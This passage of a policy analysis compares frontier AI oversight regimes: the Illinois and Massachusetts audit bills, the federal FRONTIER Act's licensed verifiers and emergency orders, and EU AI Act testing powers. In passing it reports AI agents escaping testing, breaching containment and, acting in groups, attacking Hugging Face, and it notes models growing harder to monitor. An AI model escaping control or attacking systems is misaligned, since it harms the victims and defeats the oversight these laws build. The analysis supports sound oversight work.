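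The bill has some drafting problems. Its penalty clause covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow a framework, but doesn't name a skipped audit or evaluation. The state could argue that a developer with no evaluation had failed to publish the required link to one, and the developer could reply that there was nothing to link to. The start dates also conflict. The audit and evaluation requirements begin on January 1, 2027, six months before the chapter that contains them takes effect. A developer could argue that it can't qualify as "large" until the chapter takes effect in July, which would give it until late December 2027 under the bill's 180-day grace period.

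### A developer that keeps its promises and misses the danger

A developer's framework might commit it to testing whether a single AI agent can escape its control, but include no test for large groups of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The developer could run every promised test, get the right executive's sign-off, and publish all the documents on time. Its new model could still be dangerous, because several hundred copies working together could break into a power company's network and do billions of dollars of damage, even though one copy alone is harmless.

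The Illinois auditor would report that the developer had substantially complied, with no deviations to explain, and might praise its internal controls. The public would therefore see a clean audit even though the model was dangerous. An alert auditor could add a comment about groups of agents, since nothing in the Act forbids it, but the recommendations the Act calls for are about compliance. If the developer had announced that its model posed no catastrophic risk, the auditor could question whether the statement was misleading. The developer would answer that it had tested the model as promised and believed the results, and that might well be enough.

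The yearly auditor in Massachusetts would reach the same result. The evaluator, though, would start from the bill's list of catastrophic risks, which includes cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, rather than from the developer's framework. If it thought to test the agents in groups, which the developer forgot to do, it would find the danger, state that it disagreed with the developer's risk report, and publish the finding. If it only repeated the single-agent tests, it would probably miss the danger too.

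The developer could keep selling the model after a damning report. It wouldn't have broken its framework, so the attorney general couldn't fine it for that. But if it kept telling the public that the risk was low without answering the evaluator's evidence, it would have trouble defending the claim as reasonable and made in good faith, and the attorney general could seek a penalty for a misleading statement. Customers and insurers could act on the finding sooner than the attorney general.

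The warning might also come late. If the developer released the model the day after an evaluation, the next one could be 120 days away, and after delivering its report, the evaluator would have 30 more days to publish it. By then, a downloadable model might be just as good at hacking.

Suppose instead that the model is safe, even in groups, but the executive never signed off on its release. The Illinois auditor would probably catch this, but the Massachusetts evaluator might not, since it would be looking at the risk rather than the paperwork. The missing sign-off still matters because the next model might not be safe, so Massachusetts is right to keep the compliance audit as well.

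### Would the evaluations delay defensive models?

OpenAI argues that such frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks that worry lawmakers. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that the company would rather have every state follow Illinois.

The Massachusetts bill doesn't make a release wait for an evaluation. The evaluations happen on a fixed schedule, and the state can't use the findings to stop a model. Defenders do need good models quickly, so OpenAI's objection would be strong against a bill that required approval before release.

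The evaluations could still slow developers down indirectly. METR's investigation took up a lot of OpenAI's time, and the people who can answer an evaluator's questions may be the ones preparing the next model. OpenAI can evidently find some staff time for the four assessors it agreed to let in, though it negotiated those terms itself. A company might also delay a release because it feared a bad report a month after launch. That delay isn't obviously bad, since a model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

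Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compares the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers. He says the Massachusetts evaluations would be more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. The comparison makes the Illinois audit sound stricter than it is. The state sets the standards for a car inspection, whereas an Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan. Unlike an engine, a model can also be copied, so evaluators can test it while customers keep using it.

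Fowler also complains that inconsistent state rules produce "confusion" without making anyone safer. The inconsistency is small for now, because the two states use the same thresholds and almost the same compliance audit. One audit could probably serve both with minor changes. Massachusetts's evaluation is extra work, but it doesn't conflict with anything Illinois requires. If more states add evaluations on other timetables, Massachusetts could follow California's approach and accept an equivalent evaluation done elsewhere.

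### Is every four months right?

Anthropic has called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The company wants states to adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard. Safety groups also support the proposal, and Google opposes it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

"Strongest" is probably fair, at least among state measures on catastrophic risk, but "clearest" is harder to defend because of the start dates and the penalty clause.

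Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It already publishes risk reports, so the new duties might cost it less than they would its rivals. Its employees have given more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). These were individual donations and don't show that anyone bought a vote. The bill would also bind Anthropic, which bypassed Britain's AI Security Institute in September. Under the bill, the company couldn't skip outside scrutiny altogether, though it could still release a model before that scrutiny.

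The field may not be able to do this work three times a year. If the law covered five developers, they would need about 15 evaluations a year in addition to five compliance audits. The AI Security Institute allows several weeks for its most thorough round of testing, so 120 days is enough for a well-staffed team with one client. But the developers would have to share very few full-time evaluators. The bill helps by letting a developer divide the job among specialists, so a biosecurity group could assess weapons risks while another group assesses cyberattack risks. Even so, some evaluators would be tempted to update and resubmit their last report instead of doing a new evaluation.

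The timetable could also leave a new model unexamined for months. Risk reports are due every 180 days and evaluations every 120, so an evaluator might review a report that somebody had already reviewed. A better rule would require an evaluation soon after the release of a substantially more capable model, with a longer maximum interval when no such model is released. A deadline of, say, 30 days after release would get the findings out sooner without delaying the release of defensive models, but evaluators couldn't plan their year around fixed dates.

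### The January deadline

The Massachusetts House passed its version of the economic development bill, which had no rules on frontier AI, by 148 votes to 2 on July 8. Senators replaced the text with their own on July 24. Six negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since July 30 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). One of them is Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. Governor Maura Healey, who left such rules out of her original proposal, would also have to accept them.

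New rules let lawmakers vote on negotiated bills after July 31, the former deadline, according to Healy (2026) in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*. Talks were still under way on December 3, when the House's budget chief said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiation. His Senate counterpart was more optimistic.

The negotiators could keep the whole AI section, drop it, or keep the compliance audit and leave out the evaluations. The last option would bring Massachusetts close to the uniform standard OpenAI wants. If they reach no agreement by January 5, the bill dies with the session, and supporters will need a new one. The Illinois audits will go ahead in 2028 either way, unless Congress overrides them first.

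## The FRONTIER Act and rival federal plans in the United States

Congress could replace the Illinois audits before they begin. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 House bill, would make the largest developers hire a government-licensed verifier and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. The original version would also stop states from requiring their own safety audits.

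Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. Co-sponsor Erin Houchin called a model's recent escape from testing "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office.

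Obernolte and Trahan had released a much longer discussion draft in June. It combined rules for frontier developers with programs on jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act keeps most of the frontier rules and drops the rest of the draft. The draft had put CAISI in charge of licensing verifiers and authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 through 2029. The bill gives the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints, and authorizes no money for it.

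The bill also leaves out the draft's whistleblower protections, which would have let employees win reinstatement and double back pay if their employer retaliated. Employees could still report safety incidents to Commerce in confidence, as any member of the public could, but the bill wouldn't protect their jobs.

### What each tier owes

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new or substantially modified model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
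| Large | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | A published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and registration with Commerce |
| Very large | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period | Ongoing adequacy assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

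Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of every tier above theirs in the table. The June draft set a single threshold of $500 million in revenue, so a well-funded lab with nothing to sell would have been exempt from the framework and audit requirements. The bill narrows that gap but doesn't close it, because a developer has to exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds to qualify. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants exceeding either threshold to be enough to place a developer in the top tier.

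The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois, and the auditor doesn't need a license. The important difference is that Commerce would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, whereas Illinois sets none. The federal minimum could be weak, since the bill lists topics for Commerce to cover but lets the Under Secretary decide how strict the requirements are.

The audits would start a year after the bill became law, but the top-tier assessments would not start until a year after Commerce licensed its first verifier able to take on a client. An administration that disliked the scheme could therefore delay the assessments indefinitely by not licensing any verifiers.

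### One assessment, step by step

To get a license, a verifier submits a plan that describes its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the whole AI industry. Read strictly, the independence requirement could rule out METR, which has accepted free model access from the companies it assesses, and any verifier that depends on developers' fees. Commerce would have to settle this in its rules on conflicts of interest.

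The developer then picks one of the licensed verifiers. The bill forbids developers to tie a compliance auditor's fee to the result but doesn't extend the ban to licensed verifiers' fees, so Commerce would also have to add that.

The verifier can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and a developer that refuses risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The developer can impose security rules only if they are reasonable and narrowly tailored. "Systems" presumably includes the models, though the bill doesn't mention them here. The bill also doesn't expressly require the verifier to run new tests.

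Suppose a verifier discovers that a developer's bioweapon filters don't cover its contractors' accounts, and delivers its report on March 1.

| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The verifier sends the full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| By March 15 | The developer tells the verifier what it has done, or will do, about the filters |
| By March 22 | The verifier gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
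| By March 31 | The developer sends Commerce a summary that includes the opinion, and posts a redacted copy of the original report on its website |
| By September 1 | The verifier delivers its next report, or earlier if it thinks the risks call for it |

The developer can't suppress the report because the government receives it at the same time. But the bill doesn't stop a verifier from showing the developer a draft first and softening it after feedback.

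The public would probably learn about the filters, unless the developer redacted that finding to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms". Officials who think a redaction is too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review it. But the public might never learn whether the verifier thought the fix was good enough, because the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the March 22 opinion.

The developer could also reply that it intends to do nothing. It would then have to pass the verifier's disapproval on to Commerce, but the penalties are for skipping required steps and making misleading statements. Unless Commerce's regulations went further, a developer could reject every recommendation without breaking the law.

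A verifier that learns between reports that its earlier conclusion no longer holds has seven days to file a supplement. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a verifier's findings or to respond to a critical safety incident. Reproducing findings could work like the surprise repeat checks in Gujarat if Commerce insisted on a different verifier. After the Hugging Face attack, Commerce could have ordered an investigation with a right to OpenAI's records, which METR could only request.

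If the verifier decides that a model's poor safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### The emergency order

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, its release, or its use inside the company. This power covers every frontier developer, but only those in the top tier have a licensed verifier with a duty to raise the alarm. For smaller companies, the Secretary would depend on incident reports and chance discoveries.

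The process starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgment that the risk is imminent. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

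While the provisional order is in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final order by making a written finding with reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift the order once the risk has passed. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and a person who willfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

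By default, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. An order can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so it would be most useful before release.

Developers have some reason to worry about fairness. The Secretary both issues the provisional order and decides the outcome of the hearing. Until a final order replaces the provisional one, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore keep a product off the market for six weeks.

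"Imminent" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, the risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A court might well read the definition more narrowly, but a verifier has 72 hours to make its referral and can't wait for a court to rule.

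The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes this section as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The bill expressly includes the President among those actors. If the National Security Agency found an alarming model through its own tests, it would have to persuade the Secretary of Commerce to act.

### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

The standard for all these assessments is whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

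The natural way to apply this is to compare expected values. A model passes if its expected benefits exceed the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes easily.

Now suppose that a $1 billion safeguard would halve the chance of the disaster. It would save $5 billion in expected losses, but the developer wouldn't have to add it, because the model already passes. The test compares only total benefits with total risk, whereas courts in negligence cases often consider whether another precaution would have been worth its cost. The test also sets no upper limit on risk. If the benefits were ten times as large, it would accept a ten times larger chance of the same disaster, and the people who bore the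 risk might not be the ones who benefited.

Nobody can estimate p precisely, either. If experts put it between 0.1% and 20%, the expected loss ranges from $1 billion to $200 billion, and the model could pass comfortably or fail badly depending on the estimate. A biosecurity group would also know little about how much a model is worth to banks or hospitals. The developer would have plenty of figures on that, but it would also have a reason to choose high ones.

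Some weighing of this kind is hard to avoid. A rule that tolerated no catastrophic risk could ban a model that finds software flaws for defenders because attackers might use it too. An adequacy assessment needs some standard, and King argues that technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. Commerce would set minimum requirements for assessments, though, and these could perhaps require verifiers to check whether cheap precautions are missing.

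### Immunity and the loss of a license

Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe caused by a model could sue its developer but almost never its verifier. The bill would make a licensed verifier immune from claims over catastrophic risks in the models it assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that the verifier caused through willful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The definition of willful misconduct comes from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

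The exception doesn't cover property damage. If a verifier knowingly lied about a model that later wrecked a power company's equipment, the company couldn't recover anything from the verifier.

There is a good case for some immunity, because a single catastrophe could cost billions of dollars, which a nonprofit like SecureBio couldn't pay and probably couldn't insure against. Without immunity, the most careful groups might refuse the work. But Congress could solve this problem by capping damages, or it could deny immunity to verifiers that knowingly lie. The bill bans such lies, but its fines apply only to developers, so a dishonest verifier mainly risks its license. Near-total immunity also leaves little for an insurer to cover, so insurers have little reason to monitor a verifier's work.

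The rule on licenses is much harsher. Commerce must revoke a verifier's license if the models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, even if no disaster has happened and the verifier wasn't careless. To keep its license, the verifier has to show that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer failed to carry out the fix.

A cautious verifier would respond by reporting every weakness it could think of, with a fix for each. That is better than reporting nothing, but a developer that receives 300 recommendations may overlook the three that matter. The verifier would face the most pressure when judging the developer's response, because the developer wants approval and the verifier can't blame the developer later if it approves a bad fix.

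Whether a verifier's fear of losing its license outweighs its wish to keep a client depends largely on how many clients it has. Only about five companies would be in the top tier. A verifier that works for just one of them would lose all its business if that client left, which is about as bad as losing its license. Losing the client is also more likely, because the bill lets a developer change verifiers after any report it dislikes. A verifier with four clients would lose more from a revoked license than from one client leaving, so being strict is less risky for it. A minimum term of several years would make it easier for verifiers with one client to be strict too.

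Revoking a license also gets harder when there are few verifiers. If only two were licensed, Commerce would hesitate to put one out of business, and both would know it. Fines and temporary suspensions would be more believable threats.

King is more optimistic and expects competition to produce good verifiers, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive, and because Commerce can revoke the license of one that does biased or shoddy work. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. But certified auditors in Gujarat competed with one another and still filed false reports.

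Federal verifiers would have more to fear than Gujarat's auditors did, because Commerce would receive every report and could order a repeat. Frequent, random repeats by verifiers the developer hadn't chosen would make leniency risky, but if Commerce ordered repeats only after an incident, a lenient verifier could keep its clients for years.

### Overriding the states

Federal preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That December, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

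The June draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws aimed at AI model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption, according to King. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption made it "net-negative as written".

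Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the preemption to third-party audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws, but the narrower preemption has no end date.

The sponsors listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would override. It would presumably also override Massachusetts's proposed evaluations. California's register of auditors might be unaffected, because it puts duties on auditors and the bill preempts only duties on developers.

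The preemption would take effect on enactment, but large developers would get a year to publish a federal safety framework. California has required a safety framework since January 2026, so for up to a year developers could have fewer duties than they have now.

These changes won over some critics. Bullock called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Both quotations come from King, who was arguing for the bill.

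King argues for a single standard because state laws could require duplicate reports, or even contradict each other and force companies to sell different products in different states. Duplicate reporting does burden companies, though only modestly so far, and state laws on frontier safety haven't yet contradicted each other.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. Only a few states have frontier safety laws, so the estimate is almost no help in judging what it would cost to let Illinois keep its audit requirement.

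On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a rewrite that would turn the preemption into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Her office hadn't released the full text by November 29. Even a floor can lead to disputes, and a court might have to decide which law is more protective. Massachusetts would require an evaluation every 120 days and the FRONTIER Act only every six months, but the federal act would require the verifier to have a license and would impose daily penalties for refusing it access.

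### OpenAI's support and the end of this Congress

In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI has backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. The support matters because OpenAI is large enough to need a licensed verifier itself.

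OpenAI had another reason to like the September version of the bill, because it would have blocked the Massachusetts evaluations that the company opposes. Trahan's rewrite would remove that advantage, and OpenAI may be less keen on a federal minimum that states can exceed.

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. On September 16, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a push for House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A day later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor.

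This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills not enacted by then expire. The FRONTIER Act will almost certainly have to be reintroduced in a House that Democrats control. Trahan will then be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, so her floor is probably a likelier starting point than the original preemption.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

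The FRONTIER Act overlaps with parts of Amodei's proposal. Its verifiers would have continuing access to a company's staff and systems, which is close to having evaluators inside the company. The Secretary could stop a training run, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. The power to block risky training that Amodei proposes seems broader, though its scope would depend largely on who had to prove the risk and how.

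The FRONTIER Act has no similar waiting period. Under its six-month schedule, a developer could use a new model to develop its successor before any verifier had reported on it. Sixty days would be enough for the AI Security Institute's most thorough round of testing. The waiting period would be hard to enforce without someone inside the company, because outsiders can't see which model a research team is using. Lawmakers would also have to define "much stronger" carefully, or a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

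David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (regulation bent to an industry's advantage), according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford compliance staff that a new competitor can't, and a company that helps write the rules may write them to fit what it already does. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, so the biggest companies might well be comfortable with such rules.

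The waiting period doesn't fit the charge of regulatory capture well, though. It would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model, by giving its rivals two or three months to catch up. Outside testing and evaluators with real access would also expose Anthropic to findings it couldn't control. The parts most open to capture include licensing verifiers and setting minimum requirements. The FRONTIER Act leaves both to an official whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, and a well-connected developer could influence those decisions with little public attention.

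## The European Union: outside evaluators and a regulator that can test

The European Union already has many of the powers that the FRONTIER Act would give the US government. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes developers of the most capable models test them for serious risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can also demand access to a model and test it through its AI Office. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers took effect only on August 2, 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

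Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives the consolidated text as of July 27, shows no changes to the testing power.

### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, could spread at scale, and could seriously affect the EU, for example by harming public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

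Article 55, which contains these duties, doesn't expressly require any outside testing. The explicit requirement is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can choose to sign. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the Commission, led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter.

Signing the Code is the usual way to show compliance with the Act, though it isn't conclusive proof. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. It would probably still struggle to justify using no outside evaluators, because the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls them "a key element" of assessing systemic risk under Article 55.

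The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the Commission's list as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here, and Meta refused to sign in 2025.

### When outsiders have to test, and what they get

Signatories have to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and the manipulation of large numbers of people. Before putting a model on the market, the developer must test it for each risk and have qualified outsiders test it too. The developer doesn't need outsiders if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged safe, or if it searched properly and couldn't find anyone qualified.

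Evaluators get better terms than most that developers have offered voluntarily. Samwald and colleagues list access to the model's internal activations, its raw outputs, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get past test results, relevant training data, enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers to help fix bugs that make the model look weaker than it is. The developer needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyze their questions and the model's answers.

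However, much of this access is only "as appropriate", so a developer and an evaluator could disagree about whether a test needs the model's activations. The Code also sets no fixed minimum time for testing, but gives at least 20 business days (about four weeks) as an example of what suits most risks and methods. Trump's executive order, by comparison, allows the US government *up to* 30 days.

An evaluator needs expertise in the risk in question, experience testing models, good information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets it sees. A PhD or three years of relevant work would be typical evidence of expertise. The evaluator must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, almost exactly the wording Massachusetts senators later used.

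The developer still chooses the evaluator, though it has to explain the choice to the AI Office. The Code doesn't specify how much money from one developer would make an evaluator dependent on it, and the AI Office is trying to work this out. In July 2026 it showed experts from 19 organizations a draft system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence, and some of the experts suggested criteria for scoring financial independence. The European Commission published a report on the discussion in October, but described it as the Office's current view, which could change. If the final scoring system is very strict about fees, it could disqualify specialists with only a handful of possible clients.

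After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its published rules for reporting flaws, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These rules would have given METR much more freedom than it had at OpenAI, but they cover tests of models on the market, not investigations of a company's internal records.

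### What the regulator reads and what the public reads

The developer sends the AI Office a report explaining its tests and its reasons for releasing the model. The report is normally due by the time of release and is unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. It must include all the relevant test results, how the testers elicited the model's capabilities, and at least five random samples of questions and answers from each test. The Office can ask for more samples if five aren't enough. These contents would fill several of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in public model reports.

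The report must also describe the access that outside evaluators had, or the developer can have the evaluators give this information directly to the AI Office. The second option seems better, because an evaluator that got too little time would have less reason than the developer to hide it.

The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office if they are available and confidentiality allows. The evaluators run tests but don't have to judge whether the developer's overall conclusion is right, which they would have to do in Massachusetts. The AI Office assesses adequacy instead.

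The public gets much less. A signatory publishes a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to mention outside evaluators.

Since 2025, the public has therefore learned about outside testing mostly from what companies and evaluators chose to publish. OpenAI described some of the outside testing of GPT-5, and AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic didn't necessarily break the Code by releasing Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, because it could have used another qualified evaluator or claimed an exception. The public may learn more through California's SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose what part outside evaluators played.

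### A claim that the new model is "similarly safe"

Suppose a developer released Model A in January after a full assessment, including outside tests. In October it wants to release Model B, a cheaper model that it considers no more dangerous, without new outside tests.

Model A first has to qualify as a "safe reference model". The developer must have completed the full assessment and found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received the report but need not have approved it. (A model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify without that assessment, but few new frontier models would be weak enough for the comparison to help.) The developer must also know enough about Model A to make the comparison, which the Code assumes if the developer built Model A itself. Finally, there must be no other good reason to think that Model A is unsafe.

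The developer then compares the two models in three ways:

- It looks for any materially different way in which Model B could cause a disaster.
- It runs quick benchmarks, on which Model B must score no higher than Model A, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- It checks for known differences in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

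The comparison is separate for each risk. If Model A scored 70% on the biology benchmark and Model B scored 69%, Model B might be exempt from outside biology tests. But if Model B scored 63% on the hacking benchmark and Model A scored 50%, Model B's developer would still need outside evaluators for the hacking tests.

Quick benchmarks can be misleading, as the tied virology scores of OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed. A developer could rely on such a tie to pass the benchmark part of this comparison with a model that was better at virology. The check for known differences might have caught the problem, but the developer does that check too.

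Nobody outside the company has to accept the claim before Model B goes on sale. The developer decides that the model is similar enough and gives its reasons in the report to the AI Office. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim report without delay, but that doesn't have to include the comparison with Model A. The AI Office might therefore first see the comparison three weeks after people started using Model B.

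The Office could then ask for more evidence, test Model B itself or fine the developer. But it would have to notice the problem first, and other people would have little information to help them spot it. By claiming that Model B is similarly safe on every risk, the developer can avoid publishing a summary of its report, giving outside evaluators special access after release, and sending the AI Office the usual six-monthly updates.

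If Model A later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped for Model B. That seems far too long if the problem with Model A is serious.

Model B probably could not become the reference for a Model C, though this is less clear. The reference model must normally have been through a full assessment, and Model B skipped part of one. If it could, a developer could release a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, and end up with a much more dangerous one that no outsider had tested.

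The exception still makes sense for a genuinely weaker model, because retesting it would waste the time of the few evaluators available. The AI Office could make false claims riskier by having an outsider check a random share of them, much as the engineering colleges rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat.

### What the AI Office can do

Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes requests for information as the foundation of the Office's enforcement powers, because the Office needs reliable information to judge whether a developer is complying.

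| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it means for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To check compliance | It must hand over documents and model reports |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When that information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk | It must give access to the model, which can include source code |
| Measures (Article 93) | When the developer needs to comply or reduce a risk | It may have to add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
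| Fine (Article 101) | After a violation, a misleading answer or a refusal of access | It can lose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. It can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. Before requesting access, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards. When it does request access, it must give its reasons and set a deadline. The Office's position is much stronger than AISI's, or than METR's at OpenAI.

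The Commission also appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to Stan's comparison of the European and Californian approaches. Its members serve in a personal capacity. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, and the Office can respond by evaluating the model. The Office can also act without an alert, which is only one of the reasons to investigate under Article 92. Panel members can carry out evaluations for the Commission, but they can't themselves give orders to developers.

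### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

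By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies "to get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

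The scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, and then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. These questions are broader than the seven OpenAI agreed on with METR, which did not cover whether the attack was part of a pattern. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

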